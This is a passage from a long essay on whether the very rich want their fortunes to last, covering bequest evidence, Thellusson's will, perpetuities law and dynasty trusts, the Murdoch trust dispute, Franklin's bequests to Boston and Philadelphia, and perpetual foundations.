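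Rich people have often spoken of money in terms of rank or power. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt said that "money's just a way of keeping score", and the railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that a man who gives away his surplus gives away control. Carroll admits that a love of power, pride in one's work and a plan to found a university would all produce the same pattern of saving. Hurd had already argued, using algebra, that data on wealth alone can't separate a wish to leave money from a wish to have it. Someone who values control may also want to keep it after death, which a trust can make possible.

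### What people do when they learn they will die sooner

Saving for a long old age and saving for heirs look the same in ordinary years, but a diagnosis that shortens a person's life can reveal the difference. Someone who was saving for old age now needs less money and can spend more, while someone who was saving for heirs can hand the money over or leave it untouched.

Kværner (2023), in *How large are bequest motives?*, followed 700,000 people through medical diagnoses. When a parent's life expectancy fell, the parent became more likely to transfer wealth to the next generation and transferred more of it. Wealthier parents gave more, and so did parents with more severe diagnoses. This held whether or not the illness usually requires care from relatives, so the gifts don't seem to be payment for care.

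NHH's *Inheritance is an important motive for saving*, an account of Kværner's early results from Norwegian cancer patients, reports that people with a partner kept or increased their wealth whatever their odds of survival. Single people with children reduced theirs, partly by giving money to their children. The couples' behaviour is harder to interpret as dynastic, since a dying husband may only want his wife to be comfortable.

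*Time to Give* (2025), which used hospital admissions across the whole Dutch population, found the same response. People became more likely to give money away in the years after a health shock, again with no sign that they were paying for care.

Tax partly explains the timing of gifts. Dutch parents can reduce the tax on their estates by giving some of their money away early. When the government temporarily raised one exemption for gifts to children to €100,000, gifts reached nearly 1.2% of national income in 2014 while inheritances dipped below 0.85%, according to Alessie, Angelini and Suari-Andreu (2026), in *Of Love and Other Motives*. But people who go to this trouble presumably want their children to have the money. *Wealth gifts and estate planning at the end of life* (2022), by economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, makes this argument, treating estate planning as a sign that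 a bequest is deliberate.

This is better evidence of a real wish to provide for heirs than anything in the savings records. It also raises a puzzle about the richest Americans. Kopczuk and Lupton cite research on people who were virtually certain to leave a taxable estate, yet didn't seem to use gifts during life to avoid the tax. If their heirs were their main concern, it is odd that they passed up a way to leave them more money.

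In *Utility from Accumulation*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that people who enjoy holding wealth put off giving it away, whether to family or to charity, and so have more left at death. A review in Jotwell notes that many people leave money to charity in their wills, although giving it earlier would have earned them an income tax deduction and let them see the results. Kaplow doesn't estimate how strong the enjoyment is. Rich parents may also delay giving because they worry that too much money too early would be bad for their children.

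### Equal shares

A parent who cares equally about each child's welfare should leave more to the poorer one. Suppose a parent has $10 million to leave to two children, one with $1 million and the other with $5 million. The best plan is to leave $7 million to the poorer child and $3 million to the richer, so that each ends up with $8 million.

Few parents do anything like this in their wills. Carroll reports that Wilhelm (1996) linked estate tax records to the tax returns of parents and children and found roughly equal bequests in about 80% of cases. The children's relative incomes had little effect on the split. Since only the well-off pay estate tax in America, these families are richer than those in most surveys.

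However, equal division is weaker evidence against altruism when the estate is enormous. If the parent in the example has $10 billion instead of $10 million, the altruistic plan gives the poorer child $5.002 billion and the richer one $4.998 billion, a difference too small to be worth writing into a will. Wilhelm's result is therefore evidence against the altruistic model for parents with a few million dollars, but not much evidence against it for billionaires.

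Alessie and colleagues studied nearly 590,000 Dutch inheritances between 2007 and 2021, along with gifts during life. Siblings usually inherited equal amounts, but gifts tended to favour the child with less wealth. So the same parents may give altruistically while alive but follow a rule of equal division in their wills. Dutch law allows unequal bequests, as long as each child gets at least half of an equal share.

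Parents may leave equal shares to avoid insulting any of their children, who read a will as a statement of whom their parents loved more. Parents can explain an unequal gift, such as help with a younger daughter's house, only while they are alive. Custom would also lead to equal shares. Americans, who have more freedom in their wills, divide their estates equally less often than older research suggested. Alessie and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of American parents with wills planned to divide their estates unequally, often because of stepchildren or a poor relationship with one child.

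A founder who wants a fortune or firm to last also has a reason to keep it in one piece rather than divide it equally. If every parent in the family splits their share equally among three children, each of the founder's great-grandchildren gets a twenty-seventh. Rich parents who divide their estates equally accept this dilution, unless they put the money into a trust.

### Between heirs and charity

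Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity. They put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which could yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation without reducing the principal. Billionaires' giving equals roughly 6% of that income.

The share of their annual returns that billionaires give away depends on the assumed rate of return and on what counts as giving. With a 7% return the share falls to about 4.5%, and with 3% it rises to about 10%. If actual giving were twice as high and the return only 3%, billionaires would still give about 21%. Much of the return comes from rising share prices, so an owner would have to sell part of a company to give that money away. The $50 billion given each year is about 0.3% of billionaires' wealth.

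Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the figure as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't make people give a larger share. They also report that wealth and the share people give are hardly correlated today, and that the correlation may be negative within rich countries.

But annual giving leaves out wills, which can matter far more for very rich people. Suppose a founder with $1 billion earns a 5% return, gives away 6% of that return every year, spends very little and lives for another thirty years. The fortune grows by 4.7% a year to about $4 billion, while the founder's gifts total about $190 million. The founder therefore leaves about twenty times as much money at death as they gave away while alive.

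This is why the Giving Pledge is hard to assess from yearly figures. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the pledge in 2010, and billionaires who sign it publicly promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The promise isn't legally binding. The founder in the example could sign it, give 6% of the return each year, and still keep the promise by leaving $2 billion to charity at death. The family would get the other $2 billion, twice what the founder had when signing.

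Some of the very rich have given their fortunes away, and others have passed them down for generations. Andrew Carnegie gave away over 90% of his before he died, and said he would as soon leave his son a curse as the almighty dollar. In 1995, at least 11 households on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. Carroll contrasts them with Robert Morris, reputedly the richest American at the time of the Revolution, whose fortune apparently accounts for nobody on the list. Such lists leave out families that lost their money. Most estimates from household data put inherited wealth at between 15% and 31% of the whole population's wealth, according to Kopczuk and Lupton's summary.

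Heirs and charity seem to compete less directly than one might expect. In the 1982 estate records, people with children had given slightly more to charity during their lives than childless people had, and the children's incomes made no significant difference to how much their parents left to charity. Perhaps these parents thought their children already had enough, which would mean that their wish to provide had reached its limit. Or perhaps they gave for reasons unrelated to their children. A foundation that carries the family name can also serve both charity and the donor's wish to be remembered.

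All of this evidence comes from people with far less money than the argument from abundance assumes. All billionaires together own $16 trillion, less than a sixth of the fortune that Forethought gives its imaginary dictator, and no one has observed what a person with a fortune that large chooses to do with it.

A billionaire can use money to make three children richer but not to have a million more descendants, so records of wills and gifts are almost no evidence of how many descendants the very rich would want.

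## Peter Thellusson's will and the trusts that can now last for ever

A founder can have only so many descendants, but he can still try to make a fortune last for them. The usual way is a trust. The founder hands property to trustees, who must manage it on his terms for the people he names, even after he dies. Lawyers call this power over property after death dead-hand control. English and American judges limited it for about three centuries, but many American states have since removed the limit. Founders there can now choose a trust that never ends, and their choices are some evidence of how much they want one.

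### Nine lives

Peter Thellusson, the son of a Genevan banker, came to England in 1760 with a legacy of £12,000 and made his money from financing sea cargoes and from sugar plantations in the Caribbean. He died in 1797 worth about £800,000, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010). The paper discusses his will in detail because Parliament changed the law in response to it.

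His widow got more than £2,000 a year and each of his three daughters got £12,000. Each of his three sons got £7,600, which brought the total he had given each of them over the years to £23,000. Thellusson wrote that this, together with their own success in business, would be "sufficient to procure them comfort".

The rest, about £600,000, went to trustees. That was more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790. The trustees had to buy land with the income, use the income from that land to buy more, and continue until everyone in a specified group had died. The group consisted of Thellusson's sons, any grandsons born or conceived before he died, and any of those grandsons' children who were alive by then. It had nine members, three sons and six grandsons, including twins who were still in the womb when he died.

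After the ninth death the trustees would divide the property into three, and the eldest male descendant in each son's line would take a share. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could own any of it. If no son had a male descendant left, the money would go towards paying off the national debt.

Thellusson thought that providing for his children had a limit, and that he had reached it. He used three quarters of his fortune to raise the standing of male descendants he would never meet. He wanted land for the influence it brought, and two of his sons were already in Parliament when he died. His eldest son became Baron Rendlesham in 1806.

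### The nineteen million pounds

The public worried about compound interest. At 5% a year, £600,000 grows to about £18.3 million in 70 years. The report of the first lawsuit put the lowest estimate at more than £19 million, which implies a starting sum of about £625,000 at the same rate, and mentioned other calculations that came out much higher.

Thellusson's family sued within nine months of his death. If they had won, the eldest son would have inherited the land and the family would have shared the rest. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, thought the will "so unkind and so illiberal" that the family did nothing wrong by attacking it. He upheld it anyway in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. The law already let a person postpone the choice of a final owner until people already living had died. Lord Eldon, by then Lord Chancellor, reasoned that income could therefore accumulate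 for just as long.

In 1752 a Scottish court had thrown out the whole of a similar plan. John M'Culloch, a landowner, had ordered trustees to hold back most of the rents from his estates for 60 years after he and his wife died, so that his great-grandchildren would be rich. His heirs meanwhile got a pittance. The judges objected that the family might have a great estate after some generations "and the heirs in the mean time starve". In Thellusson's case, Loughborough said it was not for him to make a new law.

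He did so in Parliament instead. The Accumulations Act 1800, which passed by 50 votes to 3, was meant to prevent "posthumous avarice". Under the Act, a person could order income to accumulate for only one of four periods:

- the giver's own life
- 21 years after the giver's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb when the giver died
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult

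Thellusson's wish was unusual in scale, but other people shared it. Loughborough told the House of Lords that several lawyers already had instructions to draft wills like Thellusson's. After the Act, some people went on ordering longer accumulations than it allowed, from ignorance or stubbornness.

Parliament did not make the Act retrospective, so it did not apply to Thellusson's own will. The last of the nine died in 1856. When the estate passed to his heirs in 1859, it was worth little more than half a million pounds.

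| How the £600,000 grows | Years | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| At 5%, with all income reinvested | 70 | £18.3 million |
| At 5%, up to the ninth death | 59 | £10.7 million |
| At 3.3%, up to the ninth death | 59 | £4.2 million |
| What the family received | 62 | about £0.5 million |

The third row uses the estate's actual income, which Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, put at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died. That is about 3.3% of £600,000. The frightening figure was too high from the start because it assumed a higher return than Thellusson's property earned.

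Legal costs explain less than a third of the rest of the gap (the amount missing from the third row), although lawyers usually get the blame. The litigation ran for about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Even if the family had paid the whole bill in the first year, the lost growth at 3.3% would come to about £1 million. Brougham noted in 1831 that the income had risen only to a little over £22,000 a year. With full reinvestment it would have been about £59,000, so most of the income must have gone on something other than productive land, or the land did badly. One historian blamed the Thellusson family's own efforts as well as the legal profession.

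### A limit of about a century

Thellusson had stayed within a limit that began with the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682). The Earl of Arundel had settled an estate on his second son, Henry, but it was to pass to a younger son, Charles, if the eldest died childless during Henry's lifetime and Henry therefore inherited the earldom. When that happened, Henry refused to give up the estate, and his lawyers argued that the earl had tried to control it too far into the future. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, decided for Charles, because the condition would be met or fail within the lifetime of someone already living.

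Later judges built this into the rule against perpetuities. A gift is valid only if it must become certain who gets it, or that nobody does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made.

Suppose a woman leaves a house in her will to the first of her grandchildren to reach 21. She can have no more children after she dies, so every grandchild will be born during the life of one of her children (or within a few months of a father's death) and will reach 21 within the time allowed. The gift is therefore valid. If she instead leaves the house to the first of her descendants to become a doctor, the gift fails, because that might be a great-great-grandson 150 years from now.

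Courts asked what could happen, however unlikely. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, describe the "unborn widow". A man leaves money to his married son for life, then to the son's widow for life, then to the son's surviving descendants. The son might divorce and marry a woman who was not yet born when his father died. Because she might outlive everyone else by more than 21 years, the gift to the descendants is void from the start.

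Lawyers learned to add a clause that rescued a trust from mistakes of this kind. They could also extend the limit by tying it to the lives of a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families or, in England, to those of all the living descendants of Queen Victoria. A determined founder could therefore make a trust last about a century. Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff give the same rough figure for the rule as a whole in an article quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

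The rule let founders provide for everyone in the family they could have known, and for the next generation until it grew up. Beyond about that point, the wish to provide for particular people gives way to a wish for permanence.

### The tax exemption with no end date

The American estate tax falls on what people own and can pass on when they die, and someone who has only the right to a trust's income for life has nothing to pass on. Before 1986, a rich woman could therefore leave a fund in trust that paid income to her daughter for life, then to her grandson for life, and then went to her great-grandchildren. The government taxed the money when she set up the trust and not again until the great-grandchildren died.

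Congress closed this gap in 1986 with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, charged at the top rate of estate tax. It exempted the first $1 million that each person gave, and whatever the exempt money earned was exempt too, for as long as the trust lasted. Congress set no time limit on the exemption because it relied on the states' perpetuities rules to end trusts.

Idaho, Wisconsin and, in 1983, South Dakota had already abolished the rule against perpetuities for other reasons. After 1986, an exempt trust in one of those states could support one generation after another without any of them paying the tax. People now call these dynasty trusts. A founder from New York could use South Dakota's law by choosing a South Dakota bank as trustee and moving the money there, which is easy when it is in shares.

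Bankers in other states wanted the same business. Delaware abolished the rule for most trusts in 1995, and the bill's official summary gave competition with Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota as the reason. Eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000, among them Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. By late 2005 Florida allowed trusts to last 360 years, Nevada 365, and Utah and Wyoming 1,000. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach say these legislatures had little or no debate about whether the rule was a good one.

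### What moved the money

American banks and trust companies report the trust assets they hold to federal regulators every year. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used these reports to compare the change in trust assets in each state that abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced every state at once, such as a rising stock market. They also allowed for other changes in state law and in local economies.

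By 2003, abolishing the rule against perpetuities had increased a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and its average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule in the period studied, so roughly $100 billion had moved, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. This estimate has a margin of error and excludes trusts run by relatives or family lawyers.

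All the gains went to states that don't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere, which suggests that the founders were paying close attention to tax. In a follow-up study, *Perpetuities or Taxes*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that states that had abolished the rule before the 1986 tax gained no extra trust business in that period.

A founder who wanted an endless trust in 1984 could have set one up in South Dakota or Wisconsin, but hardly anyone seems to have moved money there for that purpose. This is some evidence against the idea that rich people want their plans to last for ever. Some founders may not have known this was possible, since banks had little reason to advertise endless trusts before such trusts saved tax. Others may have been content with the century-long trust that a careful lawyer could already set up.

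It is still unclear why the tax exemption would lead founders to choose endless trusts, since an ordinary trust could also use it and could last until the founder's great-grandchildren inherited. An endless trust saves more tax only for later generations. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that the first people to benefit are typically great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of the founder's genes. A founder who goes to another state to save them tax may care about them a little, dislike the tax a lot, or be following an adviser who recommends the endless version because it costs almost nothing extra. Because founders gave up so little, even a very weak wish to provide for these descendants would be enough to produce the $100 billion.

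### The law in 2026

Nearly half the states have abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts or made it ineffective since 1986, by Sitkoff's count in *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection*. From January 2026, each American can pass on $15 million free of gift, estate and generation-skipping tax, so a married couple can put $30 million into a dynasty trust. Transfers above that are taxed at up to 40%.

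The table shows what $15 million becomes after a century, with and without a 40% tax every 25 years. The growth rate is net of the family's spending, fees and income tax.

| Growth kept in the trust each year | Exempt trust | Taxed every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.97 billion | $256 million |
| 3% | $288 million | $37 million |
| 1% | $41 million | $5 million |

At any given growth rate, the exempt trust ends up nearly eight times larger than a taxed one, because four rounds of tax at 40% leave only 13% of the money. But the growth rate matters more than the tax. A family that lets its fund grow at 5% and pays the tax all four times ends up with six times as much as an exempt family that spends enough to hold growth to 1%.

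The exemption also limits how much a very rich founder can protect in this way. For someone with $10 billion, the $15 million exemption covers 0.15% of the fortune. The founder can put the rest in an endless trust too, but the government taxes it when it goes in, and taxes it again either then or later as it passes down the generations.

Some of the new trusts may be legally insecure. Nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", yet five of those states have passed laws that allow perpetual trusts, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014). That post describes the same article by Horowitz and Sitkoff that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. If a court applied one of those bans, a trust could fail long after its founder had died.

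England has loosened its law, but not as far. The old rules still govern wills made before 6 April 2010 (MacKenzie and Nair, 2020, *Perpetuities and accumulations*). For later trusts, Parliament replaced them with a single limit of 125 years and dropped the restriction on accumulating income in private trusts. So an English banker could now write a will like Thellusson's and make it last twice as long as his did.

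### Rupert Murdoch against his own trust

Rupert Murdoch, who built Fox and News Corp, put control of his companies in an irrevocable family trust in 1999, when he divorced Anna Torv. After his death, his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, would have an equal say. Torv had insisted on this, according to *Rupert Murdoch's 1999 Divorce Put the Empire Into a Trust* (Beren, 2026).

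By 2023 Murdoch wanted Lachlan, who shares his conservative politics, to control the companies alone. He feared that the other three would outvote Lachlan and change the companies' direction. He wrote that letting the companies fall into the wrong hands would be a disaster and that their editorial line was important for democracy, according to NV's *Проблемний син і боротьба за спадок*, a Ukrainian news report on the court papers. Shortly before a December 2023 meeting meant to change the trust, he said that he loved all his children but that the companies needed one leader.

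A founder can't simply cancel an irrevocable trust. Murdoch's side had to show that the change was made in good faith and for the heirs' benefit, although three of the four heirs objected to it. His team called the plan Project Family Harmony. The case went to a hearing in Reno, Nevada, in September 2024.

Edmund Gorman, the probate commissioner who heard the case, recommended against Murdoch that December. He called the plan a carefully staged charade and found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in bad faith, according to Realtid's *Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte*, a Swedish account of his 96-page recommendation. He also found that the trust company and the three directors who approved the change had misused their discretion and broken their duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries.

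Murdoch's evidence of a plot included a memo that Elisabeth's representative wrote after watching *Succession*, a television drama about a media family much like the Murdochs. Gorman thought the memo was a suggestion to bring in a mediator. The public could read none of this at the time because the district court had sealed nearly everything. Nevada's Supreme Court ruled in December 2025 that the district court should have considered each document separately, as Mondaq's *Nevada Supreme Court Rules Sealing In Murdoch Family Trust Dispute Improper* explains.

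The family settled in September 2025. James, Elisabeth and Prudence left the trust with about $1.1 billion each and, according to RadarOnline's *Rupert Murdoch Family's Bitter Secret War Revealed* (2026), a tabloid account, agreed never to buy back into the companies. A new trust for Lachlan and his younger half-sisters, Grace and Chloe, will run until 2050. Murdoch got most of what he wanted by persuading three of his children to sell interests that the law had not let him take from them.

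The $3.3 billion overstates what this cost Murdoch, since the three were giving up interests they already had. The damage to his family relationships may have been the greater loss. According to the same tabloid, he invited all his children to his wedding in June 2024 and only Lachlan came.

All of Murdoch's children were going to be extremely rich either way, so the dispute was not about provision. Murdoch wanted his plan to last, and he pursued it at the expense of three of his heirs. Thellusson similarly passed over every living descendant for the sake of an estate. Both men put their wish for a lasting plan ahead of their wish to please their children.

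Murdoch also found that he couldn't predict what he himself would want. In 2023 he was bound by a plan he had accepted 24 years earlier. Nevada now allows trusts that last for centuries, but the new trust will last for 25 years.

### Do fortunes last?

Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu argued in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that large fortunes mostly don't last. Fewer than one in ten of the people on the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, were still on it in 2014. But an heir with hundreds of millions of dollars can drop off the list because new technology fortunes grew faster, or because four siblings split one estate. The turnover shows that families rarely keep their rank, and is weaker evidence of whether they keep enough money to live on without working.

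A dynasty trust protects against some of the ways families lose money. Heirs can't sell the assets to pay for a bad business, the exempt part avoids the tax on each generation, and creditors often can't reach the fund. It doesn't protect against poor investments, lawsuits or the growing number of relatives who share the income. It also adds a cost, because the trustees and their successors must be paid for as long as the trust lasts. If fees take 1% a year, the $15 million trust grows at 4% instead of 5% and reaches about $760 million after a century instead of $1.97 billion.

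No modern dynasty trust has reached its hundredth year, since the oldest date from the 1980s. Thellusson's trust is a poor guide to how they will do, because he denied his family the income and so gave them a strong reason to fight. The founder of a dynasty trust can have it pay income to each generation from the start. The founder can also let each heir decide by will how to divide their share among the founder's later descendants, so that the family can adapt.

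### Should the dead bind the living?

Parliament in 1800 feared that one family could become rich enough to endanger the state. The Scottish Law Commission thinks this worry belongs to a time when land brought political power. I'm not sure the worry has gone, given that the Murdoch trust controlled a major political news company. But a time limit on trusts is an indirect way to deal with it, since a living owner can have just as much influence.

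An older economic objection, that trusts kept land off the market, has weakened because trustees can now usually sell the trust's assets and reinvest the money. The Commission is more persuaded by the argument that each generation should be free to use property as it thinks best, in circumstances the founder couldn't have known about.

Defenders of long trusts reply that the money was the founder's, and that heirs who receive it with conditions attached are still better off than if they had received nothing. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey has also argued that a founder who can't foresee the future can plan for that by giving trustees wide discretion. This is a persuasive defence of flexible trusts, but it does little to support a founder who wants a particular plan to last for ever, because the more discretion the trustees have, the less the trust carries out the founder's own plan.

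In 2010 the Scottish Law Commission suggested dropping fixed time limits and letting courts alter a long-running trust if circumstances had changed materially. Nobody could challenge the trust during an initial period, and the court would take account of what the founder had intended. A founder who wanted to support the family would lose very little under such a system, but courts could repeatedly reconsider instructions meant to last a thousand years.

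## Foundations that outlive their founders

Founders who want a plan to last can leave their fortune to a charitable purpose and hope that strangers, rather than relatives, will carry it out. In England and America the money can serve that purpose forever, because the rule against perpetuities never limited how long money could serve a charity. Benjamin Franklin's attempt is especially useful evidence because he wrote down what he expected to happen over 200 years, and two cities tried his plan at the same time.

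### Franklin's two thousand pounds

In 1785 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in which a character called Fortunate Richard leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Benjamin Franklin, then 79, wrote back to thank him for the idea, according to the Philadelphia newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993).

Franklin's *Codicil to his Will* (1789) left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the city. Each could borrow between £15 and £60 if two respectable citizens guaranteed the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal every year, and the managers would lend it out again. Two friends had once lent Franklin the money to start his own printing business, and he wished "to be useful even after my death".

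Benjamin Franklin thought he owed his family an explanation for his bequests to Boston and Philadelphia. People who inherit an estate may have some duty to pass it on, he wrote, but he had never inherited a shilling. He was also leaving his relatives a considerable estate. When the funds reached their hundredth year, some of his descendants sued to recover the money, and the Pennsylvania courts rejected their claim.

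Franklin calculated that at 5%, £1,000 would grow to about £131,000 in a century. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges and aqueducts, and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years. That would produce £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. Franklin didn't specify how to spend this final sum, "not presuming to carry my views farther". His calculation assumed no defaults or idle money, and he expected the managers to work for nothing. He admitted that the scheme might be "a vain fancy".

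The table compares his plan, converted at $4.44 to the pound, with what happened. The figures for the first century come from Chase (1897), in *Some Great Trusts in the United States*, and the growth rates are calculated from the amounts.

| | Franklin's plan | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund after about 100 years | $581,640 | $391,169 | $87,600 |
| Kept for the second century | $138,000 | $102,000 | $27,000 |
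| Fund after about 200 years | $18 million | $4.65 million | $2.26 million |
| Yearly growth, first century | 5% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Yearly growth, second century | 5% | 4.0% | 4.7% |

Boston soon ran short of borrowers because craftsmen struggled to find guarantors and apprenticeships were dying out. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recounted in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960) that less than 6% of the fund was out on loan by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The last loan went out in about 1886. From 1827 the managers kept most of the money with a life insurance company, where it earned steady interest but did nothing for young craftsmen. Philadelphia lost money to unpaid loans and poor investments.

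*Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reported that Whitfield Bell, a Philadelphia historian, credited Boston's larger final sum to wiser investment. That explanation fits the first century but not the second, which Boston began with nearly four times as much as Philadelphia and ended with only twice as much. Philadelphia had gone on lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years, and mortgages may have earned more than Boston's safer investments.

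Small differences in the rate of return explain most of the shortfall, as they do when fees reduce the growth of a dynasty trust. Inflation took away much of the value of what was left. Bell guessed that £2,000 in 1790 had the buying power of $1 million in 1990. By that guess, the $6.5 million then in the two funds was worth only about six or seven times the original gift.

Bruce Yenawine, a historian who studied both trusts, told DeLeon that Philadelphia had stayed closer to Franklin's wishes because it kept lending to individuals. The money survived in both cities, but Yenawine concluded in his dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995), that neither had lent it continuously, and so both had failed to teach the value of industry as Franklin had hoped.

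### Employees who never met the founder

Paul Christiano noted in *Why might the future be good?* that a foundation can expand its influence only by hiring people. Their values shape what it does, so over time its values move back towards those of the people available to hire.

A made-up rate shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose each new board of trustees moves a quarter of the way from the previous board's views towards those of the public. Whatever the size of the endowment, 24% of the original gap between the founder's views and the public's would remain after five boards, and about 6% after ten.

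The Ford Foundation is the usual example. Henry Ford's son Edsel set it up in 1936, and the family later gave it most of the shares in the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, left the board at the end of 1976 after more than thirty years. In his resignation letter he called the foundation a "creature of capitalism" and complained that he saw little recognition of this in its work or in the universities it funded. No member of the family sat on the board again until 2019.

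The case is weaker than it looks, though, because the trustees broke no instructions. The Fords had written almost none, and the charter committed the foundation only to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare. The gifts of nonvoting shares had also helped the family keep control of the company without paying estate tax on most of it. The foundation's outlook did change, but Henry Ford II had helped choose the people who changed it.

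### When a court may change the terms

Founders can guard against drift by writing narrow terms, but those terms may stop making sense as circumstances change. If a charitable purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", lets a court redirect the money to a purpose close to the original. Day Pitney's *T&E Litigation Update* (2011), a law firm's newsletter, describes a scholarship for boys from two Catholic parishes who wanted to study forestry at either of two named colleges. A Massachusetts court allowed the trustee to widen it. Massachusetts also lets an institution ask the attorney general, instead of a court, to change the terms of a fund that is at least twenty years old and holds $75,000 or less.

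Cases are hard when the founder's purpose is still possible but looks like a waste of money. Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in that county. Shell then bought the oil company, and by the mid-1980s the trust was worth about $400 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby.

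The court refused in 1986. Judge Homer Thompson held that cy-près doesn't apply just because the money could do more good elsewhere, and the San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust to a new foundation in Marin. The decision upheld what Buck wrote, but it is harder to say whether it followed her wishes, since she had a much smaller sum in mind.

Franklin's Boston fund went through a similar dispute in 1958, when the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give the money to a technical school that the first century's payment had helped to build. The loans had ceased long before, and a state commission argued that the country needed technicians for its scientific race with the Soviet Union. In 1960 the Supreme Judicial Court refused to end the trust, reasoning that Franklin had meant to make gifts to the people of 1891 and 1991 as well as to lend to craftsmen, and that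 the second gift was still possible.

The fund grew from $1.58 million in 1959 to $4.65 million in 1991, but American consumer prices rose more than fourfold over the same period, so the delay left the people of 1991 with less buying power than the legislature had wanted to spend. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the same court confirmed that the trust had ended and that the city and state could choose how to use the money. All of it went to the technical school in 1994, according to Publishers Weekly.

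In Philadelphia, the mayor first suggested spending the money from Benjamin Franklin's trust on a party with the singer Aretha Franklin. A judge instead directed most of it towards helping high school graduates train for trades and applied sciences, with a committee to check every decade or so that this still fits Benjamin Franklin's intentions. Franklin meant the trust to end after 200 years, but the judge wanted it to continue, so it no longer has an end date.

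### Terms that nobody may change

The Islamic waqf gives founders stricter protection. A waqf is an endowment, traditionally of land or buildings, whose income supports a purpose the founder names, such as a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. It is meant to last forever, and jurists considered the founder's conditions almost as binding as scripture. A caretaker runs it under a judge's supervision.

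The economist Timur Kuran argues in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that founders had practical reasons to accept these limits. Rulers could seize private property but hesitated to seize property considered sacred. An owner who turned shops into a waqf could appoint himself caretaker, draw a salary and pass the post to his children.

A family waqf paid its income to the founder's descendants, or to a religious or charitable cause if the line died out. Islamic inheritance law divides most of an estate among relatives in fixed shares, but a waqf let founders keep property in one piece and choose who benefited. The income was still split among more heirs in each generation, so each share shrank. Syria abolished family waqfs in 1949 and Egypt in 1952.

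Kuran mainly criticizes the waqf's rigidity. If trade moves to another road, a waqf that supports an inn for caravans has to go on supporting it, and the caretaker can't easily combine its income with another waqf's to build something larger. In practice, judges did approve exchanges of property, and caretakers bent the rules, sometimes for their own profit. In Kuran's view, rigidity still made a system that had supplied public services well for centuries adapt badly when the economy changed.

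Stephen Girard, who was probably the richest man in America when he died in 1831, wrote terms almost as strict. He left Philadelphia $2 million for a boarding school for "poor white male orphans", barred ministers of religion from the grounds, and ordered the city never to sell his Pennsylvania land. The ban on selling turned out well because the land held coal. Chase reports that the mines brought in $571,839 in rents and royalties in 1896, and that the school, planned for at least 300 boys, had 1,536. The racial rule lasted until 1968, when black pupils entered after fourteen years of litigation. Girard had stated both rules in the same absolute language, and could not have known which one later generations would welcome.

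### For and against perpetual foundations

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in an article for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that founders can't pass on their enthusiasm, so even a good foundation decays into routine, and that society's needs change while its rules stay the same. He also objected to how many foundations would accumulate, writing that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have had to knock the tombs down to find land to farm.

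Turgot's last point bears on whether a wish for permanence has a limit. One modest endowment places little burden on later generations, but perpetual endowments accumulate, and together they can tie up a great deal of property even though each founder wanted only a small part of it.

In an 1833 essay on church and corporate property, John Stuart Mill argued that it was unreasonable to let a decision a man made on one day govern centuries he knew nothing about, especially as he might have changed his mind within a week. Mill still wanted the state to respect a founder's wishes for as long as the founder could plausibly foresee, and to stay close to them when it changed the terms. In an 1869 essay, he defended endowments because they allow experiments that neither the government nor the majority would pay for.

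Supporters of perpetual foundations add that people may give less if they expect a court or legislature to override them. The Boston case also supports them on one point, because nobody alive in 1958 had much reason to defend the residents of 1991, and the legislature would have spent their gift without the court's protection. But the fund's value fell, so protecting the gift didn't benefit those residents more than spending it would have benefited the students of 1959.

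### Founders who set an end date

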